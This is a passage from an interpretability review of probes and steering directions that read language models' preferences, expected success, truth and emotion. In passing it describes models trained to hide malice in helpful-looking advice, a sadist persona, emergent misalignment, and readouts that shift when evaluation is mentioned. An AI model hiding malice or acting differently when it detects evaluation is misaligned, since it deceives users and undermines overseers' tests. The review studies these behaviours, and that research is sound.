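A developer can also give a model a character through further training, which changes the network's weights and needs no persona prompt. If both versions of the model receive the same message, a text encoder produces the same vector for it both times, so the text alone cannot explain a difference in the readout.

Gilg and colleagues tested eleven versions of Llama 3.1 8B that other researchers had trained to be, for example, sarcastic, poetic or loving. They fitted a probe to the ordinary version's utilities and applied it to the activations of each trained version. In all eleven cases, the probe predicted the trained version's utilities better than the ordinary version's utilities did. The improvement was largest for a version trained to hide malice in advice that looks helpful. Its utilities had a correlation of −0.14 with the ordinary version's,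 but the probe's scores correlated positively with its utilities, much as they had for Kross.

The analysis favours the probe because the researchers picked the best of five layers separately for each character and compared the results with the same lenient baseline as before. Most of the characters are mild, so most of the evidence about reversed preferences comes from the malicious version.

The result for a much larger model was close to zero. Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen-3.5-122B to be a sadist on 1,485 examples. After training, the model picked the harmful task in 78% of pairs and kept nearly all its ability on tests of knowledge and arithmetic. They then fitted one probe to the ordinary Assistant and one to the sadist, and tested each probe on both personas.

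| Probe fitted to | Correlation with the Assistant's utilities | Correlation with the sadist's utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 0.94 | −0.10 |
| Sadist | 0.05 | 0.71 |

Each probe predicts its own character's choices but not the other's. The researchers call this a clear negative result, although it might count as weak transfer by the standard they used for prompted personas. For instance, if the sadist's utilities correlated with the Assistant's at −0.5, a probe whose predictions correlated with the character's choices at −0.10 would be well above the baseline, but it would still be useless in practice.

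The two experiments differ in too many ways to show why one probe transferred and the other did not. Qwen is about fifteen times the size of the Llama model, and Gilg and colleagues suggest that larger models may have the capacity to represent different characters' preferences separately. The sadist is also more extreme than most of the Llama characters, and the researchers trained it with a different method.

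The training method could matter a good deal, since different methods changed truth-probe scores by different amounts. Sturgeon and colleagues scaled these scores so that 0 is a model's average for false statements and 1 is its average for true ones. Training Llama 3.3 70B on answers written in character raised the score of a historical figure's false beliefs by only 0.05. The method used to create the eleven Llama characters, which also trains the model on its own descriptions of itself as the character, raised it by 0.12. The largest rise was 0.28, for falsehoods about historical atrocities after training on bad medical advice. Such narrow training can make a model behave badly in unrelated areas, which is called emergent misalignment.

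Emergent misalignment also rotated the direction that separates true from false. The cosine between truth probes fitted before and after the training was about 0.58, so Sturgeon and colleagues fitted new probes to each trained model. Half of the sadist's training examples were bad medical and financial advice of this kind, so the training may have rotated the preference direction as well, leaving the Assistant's probe pointing in the wrong direction. Fitting a single probe to both versions of Qwen would test this. If it predicted both sets of utilities well, the two characters would share a usable direction that was missed when the probes were fitted separately.

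## Feedback and facts that change how well things are going

The prompt "You adore cheese" states the attitude that the researcher then looks for in the readout. Feedback such as a user's +1 after an attempt indicates only that the attempt worked, which should raise the model's estimate of its chances of success. Jiang and colleagues built the value axis, their readout of expected success, from conversations with this kind of feedback.

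### A guessing game with a hidden criterion

In each conversation, the user supplies a paragraph and the player has to rewrite it to meet a secret criterion. The user answers each attempt with +1 or −1. The player gets up to five attempts per paragraph, and the criterion stays the same across paragraphs. Of the 50 criteria, 15 concern form, such as including a colon, and 35 concern content, such as mentioning a musical instrument.

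Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 300 of these conversations, imitating the way Qwen3-8B reasons. The researchers used scripted conversations because real games were too noisy and because a script let them decide when the player works out the criterion. The player does so at a random point from the second to the sixth paragraph, and every first attempt after that succeeds. The researchers ran the finished conversations through Qwen3-8B and recorded its activations.

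In their example, the criterion is to include a dash. The player first rewrites a sentence about the weather in the past tense and receives −1. It then adds a dash and receives +1. The next paragraph is "I just ate a sandwich." The player remarks that the criterion must be the dash and writes "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it."

This attempt succeeds at the dash. The researchers average the activations over the words after it, "and I absolutely loved it", and subtract the average over the words before it, "I just ate a sandwich". They do this once per conversation, for the first paragraph after the discovery, and average the results:

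v = (1/N) Σ (mean activations after success − mean activations before success)

The sum runs over all N conversations. A new text's score is the cosine between v and the activations at each token, averaged over the tokens.

Both halves of the sandwich sentence follow the same −1 and +1 feedback, so the subtraction does not compare good feedback with bad. The feedback matters because it made the dash valuable.

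An axis built this way could register either a high level of expected success or a recent rise in it. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* reports separate neurons for the two: "value neurons" for the level and "dopamine neurons" for the errors used to correct an estimate. Averaging over all the words after the dash favours a signal that lasts, which suggests that the axis registers the level.

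### New criteria, mathematics and code

Jiang and colleagues first tested the axis on 25 criteria that they had not used to build it. At layers 21 and 22, a token after the success scored higher than a token before it in more than 95% of random pairs (an AUROC above 0.95), compared with the 50% expected by chance.

However, the tokens after the success also come later in the paragraph, so a direction that encoded only position would pass this test. The other tests do not have this problem.

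For one of them, Qwen3-8B answered 455 questions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The researchers counted it as confident in an answer if more than half of its 100 replies called that answer correct. The axis, read just before the reply, separated confident from unconfident cases with an AUROC above 0.75. When the researchers supplied the reply, "yes" scored higher on the axis than "no". The order reversed when they asked whether the answer was incorrect, so the axis does not simply respond to affirmative words. This test compares the axis with the model's stated confidence, which may be wrong.

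The researchers also generated ten attempts at each question. They counted an attempt as backtracking if it contained a phrase such as "Wait" or "Let me recheck", and about a third did. These attempts scored lower on the axis than others of comparable length, and the score dropped sharply just before the phrase. Activations don't depend on later tokens, so the phrase cannot have caused the drop, but the text before it may already have expressed doubt.

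The code test compared correct solutions to 225 programming problems with damaged versions of those solutions. The correct version tended to score higher. The separation was largest when the lines were shuffled (Cohen's *d* of 1.05), followed by when variable names were replaced with single letters (0.69). If the scores are normally distributed, these are equivalent to AUROCs of about 0.77 and 0.69. Real bugs and syntax errors were harder to detect.

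That order is hard to explain if the axis measures expected success, because a bug stops a program from working and renaming variables does not. The axis may partly reflect how well-written or familiar the code looks.

### Steering confidence and backtracking

Adding the axis to Qwen3-8B's activations made the model predict more often that its answer would be correct, and subtracting the axis made it do so less often. Both effects reversed when the question was whether the answer would be incorrect. Adding the axis also made backtracking rarer, and subtracting it made backtracking more common. In programming, adding the axis produced shorter solutions with fewer comments, while subtracting it produced long solutions with rambling explanations.

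By itself, an effect on backtracking would be weak evidence that a direction represents expected success. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, compared two directions in three 32-billion-parameter models. They built a confidence direction by contrasting cases where the model rated its confidence high or low on a scale from 0 to 9, and a commitment direction by contrasting the last answer in a chain of reasoning with earlier answers that the model re-examined.

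For each direction, the table shows the change from downward to upward steering in the probability that a word such as "Wait" comes next and in the confidence rating. Each figure is for the version of the direction that did best on that measure.

| Model | Confidence direction: backtracking word | Confidence direction: rating | Commitment direction: backtracking word | Commitment direction: rating |
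|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.59 | 4.7 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.65 | 4.3 | 0.64 | 1.2 |
| Distill 32B | 0.74 | 6.1 | 0.81 | 0.6 |

The two directions control backtracking about equally well, but only the confidence direction has a large effect on the model's stated confidence. A direction can therefore change whether a model stops or carries on while barely affecting how confident it says it is. The value axis changed both in Qwen3-8B, so confidence explains the axis better than a tendency to stop does. Results from Cheng and colleagues also make it more likely that larger models have something similar, although they derived their direction from stated confidence and used no feedback.

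### Confidence in a reply and liking for an option

The models that Jiang and colleagues trained to prefer a particular word show how much confidence and liking can differ. In ten of them, the share of trials in which the value axis scored that word above the other options rose from 24.1% to 35.9% in the assistant's reply, but only from 19.3% to 20.2% in the user's list. Chance was 25%.

The same guessing games also yielded a direction, called the boundary axis, that behaves more like a preference. It contrasts the paragraph in which the player discovers the criterion, before any +1, with the next paragraph, after the first +1. Training raised the readout along this axis on the preferred word, both in the reply and in the user's list. Steering a listed option along the boundary axis made the model choose it more often (44.1% of the time instead of 37.7%), while steering it along the value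 axis did not. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the boundary axis encodes how good something is, in the sense of being likely to earn the user's approval.

The boundary axis is therefore the more natural one to compare with Gilg and colleagues' preference vector. However, the two paragraphs differ in more than the +1. The second also comes later in the game, and the player sounds surer of the criterion in it.

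Real user prompts also suggest a difference between confidence and preference. Jiang and colleagues measured the value axis just before the model replied to each of more than 57,000 prompts. In the quarter with the highest scores, 33% asked the model to extract information from a text, compared with none in the lowest quarter. Low-scoring prompts were more often open-ended or politically sensitive. In Gilg and colleagues' tests, Gemma strongly favoured fiction and mathematics. The two studies used different models, but a model plausibly expects to do well at filling in a form from a supplied text without preferring that task.

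The two kinds of value can still affect each other. When Jiang and colleagues told the trained models to use their preferred word in naming functions and variables, the models wrote shorter programs with fewer comments, much as they did under upward steering. Naming a variable "vase" does not make a program more likely to work, so if the axis estimates success at the programming task, it is responding to irrelevant information. Alternatively, the training may have given the model a second goal of using the word, and the axis may combine progress towards both goals.

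### Learned reward or a finished pattern

In the sandwich example, the dash has earned a reward, but it also completes a visible pattern and carries out a stated plan, since the player has just announced that the criterion is a dash. The axis could reflect any of these three things. The test on new criteria does not separate them, because a paragraph that meets its criterion always completes a rewarded pattern.

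A suitable control would keep the sandwich sentence the same and change the earlier feedback. In one history, attempts with a dash earned +1. In the other, they earned −1 and some other feature earned +1. The player's remark about the dash would have to be absent from both histories or identical in both. If r₊ and r₋ are the rises in the readout at the dash in the two histories, the part due to learned reward is

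D = r₊ − r₋

If the readout rises by 0.10 after the dash has earned +1 and by 0.08 after it has earned −1, only 0.02 of the rise depends on the reward. The rest comes from the pattern, its position or the announced plan. A second version could tell the model that −1 marks success, to check whether the readout depends on the meaning of the feedback or just the symbol.

Training experiments provide some evidence that the readout reflects learned reward. Jiang and colleagues measured the readout on preferred words in ordinary sentences before and after training, and it rose about 25 times as much as on control words. Because the sentences were the same both times, a pattern visible in the text cannot explain the rise.

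In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, researchers trained models with rewards and punishments in a maze made of symbols with no obvious emotional meaning, then extracted directions for rewarded and punished paths. The punishment direction aligned with negative emotion concepts, and steering with it produced backtracking, refusals and expressions of uncertainty, even in models not trained on the maze. The effects also appeared when the researchers swapped which symbols earned reward. Training thus seems to connect reward to a direction that the model already has. A +1 in the prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so it may not make that connection.

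### Emotion readouts when the facts change

Readouts of emotion concepts can also respond to facts. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) identified directions for these concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated part of that work on Gemma-2-27B before its training as an assistant. The main axis of the 171 emotion directions correlated with human ratings of pleasantness at 0.72, compared with 0.81 in the original study. A model can therefore organise emotions much as people do without having an assistant character. That organisation may help it describe other people's feelings, so an emotion readout does not by itself measure how favourable something is to the model.

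The reading also depends on which token is chosen. At least 52% of Hollowell's directions peaked on tokens that do not express a concept. Even in texts that name the emotion, the peak fell on that word only 6.1% of the time.

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, tested the effect of a changed fact more closely, using a direction for pain. They built one in each of 25 open models by contrasting sentences about painful situations with sentences about fear, anger, harmless sensations and other controls. They then scored descriptions of injuries that explicitly state that the person feels no pain. On a standardised scale, painful sentences averaged about +0.7 to +0.9, depending on the model, and the descriptions of painless injuries about −0.4 to +0.3.

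If the pain readout reflected only word association, it would drop little or not at all on the numb sentences, since they still describe injuries and explicitly deny pain. Word association may explain the score that remained, because the numb sentences scored above all the other controls in every model. In conversations, the pain readout rose when someone targeted the model with harm but not when the user was suffering, while the readouts for fear and negative emotion did the reverse. So the pain readout passes a version of the "Anna adores cheese" test.

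Repeated failure is closer to the feedback in the guessing game. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, gave three open models programming tasks that no honest solution could pass, because either the speed requirement was unattainable or a test contradicted the specification. The models edited their code and ran the tests over several turns. In all three, a readout for fear rose as they worked. Scherbakov and colleagues consider this consistent with a response to accumulating failure. But every task was impossible, so the rise could also come from the growing length of the conversation. A comparison with solvable tasks that take the same number of turns would show how much of the rise depends on failure.

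Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, used steering instead of differences in the text to make one option seem better or worse. They had models write about two meaningless "zones", then ran the same text through the model again while steering it in a positive or negative direction during the passages about one zone. They then turned the steering off and asked the model to choose a zone. The earlier steering still shifted the choice in five of seven models. It had a similar effect when the passages described someone else's visit, and it equally affected predictions of what a third person would choose. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the models represented the valence as a property of the zone, available to anyone choosing. Because the valence didn't come from information in the prompt, the result shows that a hidden favourable state can become attached to an item,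 but not which facts would create that state.

### Facts compared with instructed likings

A failed test cannot work as a request to choose something, the way "You adore cheese" can. The guessing game falls in between, because its rules require the player to satisfy the criterion. The feedback changes which action serves that goal, but not the goal itself.

Mentioning Wood Labs, the fictitious evaluator of AI systems, can also raise the readout. Jiang and colleagues built a value axis for a Nemotron model and compared prompts that mention the company with prompts about ordinary use. The two sets scored almost the same in the original model. In the version that had learned about Wood Labs, the prompts mentioning the company scored higher, with a *d* of about 0.7. Since both versions received the same prompts, the difference comes from the training. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model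 may associate evaluation with reward, or that evaluation tasks have clearer criteria for success.

The tests of stated likings, such as the one with biographies, compare many tasks under the same prompt, but the Wood Labs result compares two sets of prompts, and the rise in fear is a change over a whole programming session. Either of these two results could be a shift that all items share. A fact that affects only one of two tasks, such as a missing file that the spreadsheet task needs and the poem does not, would let researchers compare tasks under the same prompt without telling the model what to like.

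### When the consequences change

Such a fact could also be about what happens after the model chooses, like the forecast in the umbrella example. Two literature searches found no 2026 study that changes an option's consequences and reads the option's value from activations.

The closest study is *Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026), which varied whether a gain or loss was still on paper or already realised. An investor who still holds a fallen share may recover the money, but not after selling it. People tend to take more risk after paper losses and less after realised ones. Walsh and Barkett used 756 matched pairs of prompts to build a direction in Gemma 3 4B that also separated the two situations in new prompts.

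This direction represents a descriptive feature, the status of the outcome, and had little connection with the model's decisions. Within matched pairs, the correlation between the change in the readout and the change in the amount wagered was only 0.07. Steering left the median wager unchanged at every strength tested.

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) changes consequences more directly, but it studies choices. The model chooses between a gamble and a sure amount, both in tokens. The gamble stays the same, but an added explanation links the final number of tokens to extra computing power for the recipient, stronger steering of its future responses towards helpful behaviour, or money at ten dollars per token.

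Applying the preference vector to the options under each explanation would add a readout from activations to this design. The most informative version would use two explanations that differ by one word, so that more tokens are good for the recipient under the first and bad under the second. If the model chooses the larger payout under the first and the smaller under the second, a readout of its evaluation should also reverse, while a readout of the amounts or the odds would stay the same.

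<!-- Note for the editor: the dose test from Sofroniew and colleagues is left out. The research notes record that a tool barred the paper and said not to seek it elsewhere, and Anthropic's own summary may fall under the same bar, so nothing here draws on it. Scherbakov and colleagues' repeat of that test is also left out, because its text and figures were not in the supplied material. -->

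## Irrelevant context and long conversations

A weather forecast should change a readout of how favourable an umbrella is, but the day of the week should not. Most tests of value readouts have supplied relevant information, like the forecast. The clearest design for testing both relevant and irrelevant information comes from research on truth probes, which separate true statements from false ones. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) placed a premise before a statement and measured how much the probe's reading of the statement changed. They used Llama 2 7B and 13B, and OLMo 7B with and without instruction training. These models are several generations old, so the results are a poor guide to current ones, but the design can be used with any readout.

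### Altering the premise

The researchers use two datasets. One describes pictures that the model cannot see. The premise might be "Four children are playing in some water", and the hypothesis, which is the statement to judge, might be "The children are wet". The other dataset, EntailmentBank, uses school science. For example, the premise that New York lies in the northern hemisphere bears on whether its shortest day falls in December or June. The prompt labels each sentence "correct" or "incorrect". The researchers read the probe at the hypothesis's label, once when it is "correct" and once when it is "incorrect", and combine the two readings into a probability that the hypothesis is true.

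Write p(h) for this probability without a premise and p(h; q+) for the probability after a premise labelled "correct". The premise effect is

PE = p(h; q+) − p(h)

The premise's effect should be positive if the premise supports the hypothesis and negative if it contradicts the hypothesis. An effect in the wrong direction counts as an error equal to its size.

Four further scores divide an unwanted change by the premise effect:

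- **Corrupted premise.** Random letters replace the premise's words, and E1 = |p(h; random) − p(h)| / |PE|.
- **Unrelated premise.** A sentence about something else replaces the premise, and E2 = |p(h; unrelated) − p(h)| / |PE|.
- **Negated premise, taken at its word.** The premise stays but its label becomes "incorrect", and E3 = (p(h; q−) − p(h)) / PE, or zero if that is negative.
- **Negated premise, label ignored.** The prompt is the same as for E3, and E4 = |p(h; q−) − p(h; q+)| / |PE|.

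E3 and E4 are based on opposite expectations about how a model should treat a premise labelled "incorrect". E3 measures how much support the premise still provides, which should be none if the model accepts what the prompt asserts. E4 measures how much effect the label has, which should be none if the model relies on its own judgement of the premise. A readout that responds to the premise cannot score zero on both.

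The invented probabilities below show one case.

| Text before "The children are wet" | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | |
| "Four children are playing in some water" is correct | 0.80 | PE = +0.30 |
| A string of random letters is correct | 0.56 | E1 = 0.06/0.30 = 0.2 |
| "Man walking by a corner market with graffiti" is correct | 0.41 | E2 = 0.09/0.30 = 0.3 |
| "Four children are playing in some water" is incorrect | 0.62 | E3 = 0.12/0.30 = 0.4 and E4 = 0.18/0.30 = 0.6 |

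The premise effect has the right sign, so there is no directional error. If the hypothesis had been "The children are dry", the same effect would have had the wrong sign, giving an error of 0.30.

Dividing by the premise effect allows a fair comparison between probes that respond strongly and those that respond weakly, but it inflates the scores when the effect is tiny. For example, with a premise effect of 0.02, an irrelevant change of 0.03 gives a score of 1.5. Schouten and colleagues therefore report trimmed means, which leave out the most extreme cases.

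### How the truth probes did

The probes responded to relevant premises, but many responded about as much to irrelevant ones. These are the results on EntailmentBank for probes fitted by logistic regression, each at the layer where it was most accurate:

| Model and fitting data | Layer | E1, random letters | E2, unrelated premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, no premises | 16 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
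| Llama 2 7B, with premises | 18 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Llama 2 13B, no premises | 17 | 1.80 | 1.45 |
| Llama 2 13B, with premises | 17 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

A score of 1.04 means random letters moved the reading about as far as the real premise did. Including premises in the fitting data reduced the errors considerably. The larger model was not consistently better.

The choice of layer involved a trade-off between E1 and accuracy. In the 13B model, the probe fitted without premises had a lower E1 at layer 9 than at layer 17 (1.04 versus 1.80), but it was also less accurate (63% versus 93%). Schouten and colleagues also looked for a layer that represents the hypothesis's truth before the premise has affected it, but found none, because at every layer where a probe did better than chance, it already responded to premises.

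Instruction training made the reading from OLMo's later layers depend more on negation, that is, on whether the premise was described as correct or incorrect in the prompt. This suggests that the trained model more readily treats statements in a prompt as true. A chat model may similarly treat "You adore cheese" as true.

Negation had a much weaker effect in the picture dataset. For one Llama 2 7B probe fitted with premises, the average probability of a supported hypothesis was 0.51 without a premise, 0.90 after a premise labelled "correct" and still 0.81 after the same premise labelled "incorrect". The model has no access to the picture, so it has little basis for judging the premise itself. Word association is a more natural explanation, since a sentence about water makes wet children more plausible whatever its label. The probe was also fitted only on affirmed premises, so the regression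 had no examples from which to learn the label's effect.

The researchers also moved the activations of affirmed premises against the truth direction in layers 8 to 14 of Llama 2 13B. The probability of supported hypotheses then fell by up to about ten percentage points, and the probability of contradicted ones rose. So a premise's position along the direction partly determines the value read for the next sentence.

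### The same tests for a value readout

In a value readout, an item, such as a task about cheese, takes the place of the hypothesis, and the added context takes the place of the premise. The table gives an example of each test and its nearest equivalent among the value studies described.

| Test | Context before the cheese task | Nearest test of a value readout |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | "You adore cheese", then "You hate cheese" | Gilg and colleagues ran it |
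| Corrupted context | "Yeb upofe qhwark" | None |
| Unrelated context | "You love collecting vintage postcards" | Partial versions for survey values, utilities and the preference vector |
| Negated context | "It is not true that you adore cheese" | Opposites such as "hate", but no plain negation |

The postcard sentence is the neutral interest in Gilg and colleagues' biographies. An equivalent of E2 would divide the change that the postcard sentence causes in the cheese task's score by the change that "You adore cheese" causes, with both measured from a prompt that contains neither sentence. Tasks that a stated liking does not target provide a related check. In the researchers' plot, these tasks lie near the diagonal, so their scores changed roughly in step with the model's choices. This is reassuring about the probe, but the remark about cheese may still have affected other tasks.

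The placebo prompts with house numbers tested whether unrelated context affects survey values, and most models failed. Utilities were more stable in one test, in which Mazeika and colleagues embedded their preference questions in long, technical logs of software engineering work. The preference rankings of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini remained close to those from direct questions, and the average utilities stayed stable as more of the log appeared. This test used the models' choices, so it doesn't show whether a probe's readings would have been equally stable.

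By contrast, *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that the setting in which a model is deployed changes its ranking of countries. Both results can hold if a software log gives the model no reason to answer differently but a deployment setting suggests a role or an audience. It is debatable whether such a setting is relevant, and a researcher has to decide that before counting a change as an error. Random letters avoid this problem because they clearly give no reason for a preference to change.

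A plain negation, such as "It is not true that you adore cheese", would provide evidence that "You hate cheese" cannot. If the model accepts the statement, the cheese score should return to about its starting point, or slightly below. If the score reflects word association, it would stay raised. If it reflects only the tone of the sentence, it might fall as far as it does after "You hate cheese". The expectation behind E4 also applies here, because a model with a settled liking for mathematics might reasonably keep it when told that it has no such liking, and its choices would show whether it had.

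The most thorough controls of this kind are again in work on truth probes. Sturgeon and colleagues put up to 32 biographical questions and answers into the prompt to suggest a historical figure without naming one. This lowered the scores of falsehoods the figure believed, but by less than it lowered the scores of falsehoods on the same topics that the figure would have rejected. Neither of their two controls, neutral facts of the same length and facts shuffled from other figures, reproduced this effect. A study of preferences could use the same design with a cheesemaker's biography.

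### Opposite day

Irrelevant sentences test whether a readout moves when it should not. Long conversations raise a further problem, because they can reverse a readout altogether. Lampinen and colleagues studied this in Gemma 3, mainly the 27B version, with yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" They gave the model each question with the factual answer and again with the other one, and read the activations at the word "Yes" or "No". If φ(q, a) is the probe's score for answer a to question q, with a⁺ factual and a⁻ not, their margin score is

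margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

The sum runs over all questions, and each question contributes the factual answer's score minus the other answer's score. If the factual answer scores 3 and the other −2, the question contributes 5. If the scores become −1 and 2, it contributes −3, and the probe classifies both answers wrongly. The subtraction cancels any shift that the two answers share, such as the one that occurred when a conversation about consciousness made all answers look somewhat less factual.

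In the simplest experiment, the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. Two questions with false answers follow. After this script, the margin for new science questions was negative, and a direction fitted to questions about ethics also reversed. The model's answers reversed too, and its accuracy on the general questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. Qwen3 14B showed the same reversals, with more noise.

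Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their direction encoded which answer the prompt called for, which is normally the true one. They therefore refitted it by regression on questions from both the empty prompt and the opposite-day prompt, labelling the answers by their truth in both cases. This required a direction that separated true answers from false ones regardless of which the prompt asked for. They used this more robust direction in the experiments that follow.

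### Conversations that reverse one topic

The researchers next replayed two conversations that Gemma had not written. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it begins by describing the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. The margin for general science questions stayed roughly the same in both, but the margin for questions on the topic of the conversation became negative. The answers that Gemma itself gave changed in much the same pattern:

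| Questions | Accuracy, empty prompt | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | |
| Chakras | 77.8% | | 0% |

The reversals occurred in conversations that Gemma had not written, and a version of the consciousness conversation in which Gemma wrote its own replies had a similar effect. They appeared about a third of the way through the network, where the probe could first reliably detect factuality, and persisted in later layers.

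Length alone cannot explain the reversals, because the scripted argument between two copies of a model repeatedly flipped the readings back. In another test, the researchers ended the chakras conversation with one added exchange, in which the user reveals that the conversation was an evaluation and the model criticises its earlier replies. This moved the margin for chakra questions a good part of the way back.

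Subject matter alone does not explain them either, because the story about a conscious model had a weak effect. A story about a civilisation inside the sun barely changed the readings.

The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12B version of Gemma 3 and nearly absent in the 4B version. The 4B model may follow long contexts less well, so this is not clear evidence about the effect of size itself. Qwen3 14B answered 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly in an empty prompt, which is about chance, so there was no baseline from which to measure a reversal.

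### Has the item changed, or the direction?

A reversal has two possible explanations. The model may now represent the item differently, and the direction correctly registers the change. Or the direction may no longer measure what it did when the researcher fitted it. For example, after the chakras conversation, Gemma might represent claims about chakras as true, or the "factuality" direction might now register what a character who believes in chakras would say.

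*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) gives an example that favours the second reading. Tran fitted a probe to predict whether a model's first answer to a factual question was correct, then kept the probe's weights fixed while the user replied. A readout of truth should rise only if the answer becomes correct. In Qwen2.5-7B, the readout also rose on 79 of 80 questions where the model was asked again and repeated a wrong answer. Tran concludes that the readout tracks whether an answer persists rather than whether it is true. Results from Llama 3 8B gave some support for this, but four other models did not show the pattern on held-out questions.

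The probe may never have measured truth alone. A model may also tend to keep its first answers when they are correct, and a regression on first answers cannot separate truth from this tendency if the two occur together. The same problem could explain why fitting on opposite-day prompts did not prevent the later reversals. Suppose, hypothetically, that the activations carry three signals about each answer: whether it is true, whether it follows the prompt's rules, and whether the current character believes it. For a factual answer, the signals would be as follows.

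| Context | True | Called for by the rules | Believed by the character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | + | + | + |
| Opposite day | + | − | + |
| After the chakras conversation, science question | + | + | + |
| After the chakras conversation, chakras question | + | + | − |

With opposite-day examples added, the regression puts no weight on the rules signal, because it no longer predicts the label. But truth and the character's belief still agree in every training example, so the examples don't determine how to divide the weight between them. A penalty on squared weights gives the stronger signal more weight. If the belief signal is twice as strong as the truth signal, it also gets twice the weight and contributes four times as much to the score. A factual answer then scores 1 + 4 = 5 in the first three rows and 1 − 4 = −3 in the last.

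This reproduces the observed pattern, in which the values hold for the science questions but reverse for the chakras questions. The direction's composition stays the same throughout, and only the label "factuality" was too narrow. Lampinen and colleagues have not established the mechanism, but this one would fit their role-playing account.

The same confusion can arise with a preference probe. When the Assistant chooses between tasks without a persona prompt, the task it likes will often also be the one that suits its character and satisfies the user. The harm gap's change of sign under the evil persona can therefore be interpreted in the same two ways.

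### Anchor items, several contexts and behaviour

Items that the context gives no reason to revalue can serve as controls, as the general science questions did in the conversations. They kept their margins while the chakras questions reversed, so the direction had not reversed for every question.

With a value readout, anchors can also correct for changes of scale. If s is an item's score before the new context and s′ its score afterwards, the researcher fits

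s′ = αs + β

to the anchors alone. Suppose three anchors move from −2, 0 and 2 to −1.5, 0.5 and 2.5. Then α is 1 and β is 0.5, so all scores have shifted upwards by 0.5. A cheese task that started at 1 should now score 1.5. If it scores −1.5, its own change is −3. Had the anchors moved to 2, 0 and −2, α would be −1, and a cheese task that went from 1 to −1 would have done only what everything else did.

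Utilities also need anchors, because choices determine only the differences between them. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* warns that standardising each context's utilities separately confuses real shifts with a moving baseline. For example, suppose each context's utilities are shifted to average zero. If one of four items rises by 4 and the others do not change, that item will appear to rise by 3 and each of the others will appear to fall by 1.

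Anchors far from the topic can still give the expected readings when the direction has become misleading, as the science questions do in the invented mechanism. Better anchors would be questions about chakras that a believer and a sceptic would answer the same way, such as whether the idea comes from India. For a conversation in praise of cheese, suitable anchors might include tasks about milk, as long as the model's choices between them have not changed.

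Fitting the direction across several contexts helps only if the rival signals differ in some of them. Opposite day separated truth from the prompt's rules. Separating truth from a character's beliefs would take conversations like the one about chakras, with the answers still labelled by whether they are true. For preferences, the labels would be utilities fitted to the choices made in each context. Gilg and colleagues did this with several personas, and the resulting probe transferred better to a character that was not in the training data. A probe fitted this way must rely on signals that track choices in all the training contexts, but signals that matched in those contexts may still differ in a new one.

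Agreement with the model's behaviour means different things for a truth probe and a preference probe. The truth about chakras does not depend on the conversation, so a truth probe that reverses along with the model's answers has failed to detect truth. A preference probe should follow the model's choices, so if the readout for cheese tasks and the choices reverse together, the readout is still measuring preference in the new context. If only the readout reverses, its meaning has probably changed. The exchange that ended the chakras conversation produced a smaller mismatch of this kind, in which the margin for general questions shrank while accuracy on them stayed at 94.8%. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that criticising its earlier replies may have made the model less confident.

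They also found that adding a direction could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. They fitted this direction just before the answer to predict whether the answer was "Yes". In an empty prompt, adding it made "Yes" more likely for the chakras questions, but after the chakras conversation it made "No" more likely. The effect did not reverse after the consciousness conversation. This is direct evidence that a direction's effect can depend on context, although this direction is different from the one used for the margin scores.

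Prompts that had Llama 3.3 70B play Darwin and others barely moved a truth probe's readings, so not every change of role reverses them. The placement of the statements is unlikely to be the reason, because Sturgeon and colleagues put them in the user's message, and moving them to the model's own reply changed little. The reason could be a difference between the models, or the effect of a long conversation in which the model appears to have already argued for a position.

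Their behavioural tests show why a stable readout needs checking too. They put a false belief into the model's reply, asked whether it was sure, and counted how often it defended the claim. Llama models trained on in-character answers defended it 14.2% of the time. Models also trained on their own descriptions of themselves as the character defended it 62.3% of the time, slightly more than the 56% for the model with emergent misalignment. Yet their truth readings had risen less than half as much as that model's.

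## Whether the readout drives choice or follows the prompt

A preference readout could track a model's preferences without affecting its choices, just as a speedometer tracks a car's speed but moving its needle by hand does not make the car go faster. For example, the score for a cheese task might rise whenever the model's preference for cheese increases, while other activations that change at the same time determine its choice.

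The tests with stated likings and personas cannot rule out that the readout follows the prompt without driving choice, because they change the prompt, which affects everything after it. Steering leaves the text unchanged, so if the model then chooses differently, the added direction caused the change.

### Steering one task against another

While Gemma processed a choice between two tasks, Gilg and colleagues added the preference vector to the activations of one task's tokens and subtracted it from the other's:

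x′ = x + c·m·u for the steered task

x′ = x − c·m·u for the other task

Here u is the preference vector scaled to length 1, m is the average length of the activations at that layer, and c sets the strength. With c at 0.06 in layer 23, Gemma chose the steered task about 99% of the time, compared with about 1% when c was −0.06. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The test used 150 pairs of tasks, each in both orders. Steering worked about as well when one task was harmful and the other harmless.

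The 1% and the 99% are one result. When c is negative for one task it is positive for the other, so each run counts once toward each figure. Without steering, the share is 50%, because each task in a pair takes its turn as the steered one. Steering therefore moves the share from 50% to 99%, which is still close to complete control.

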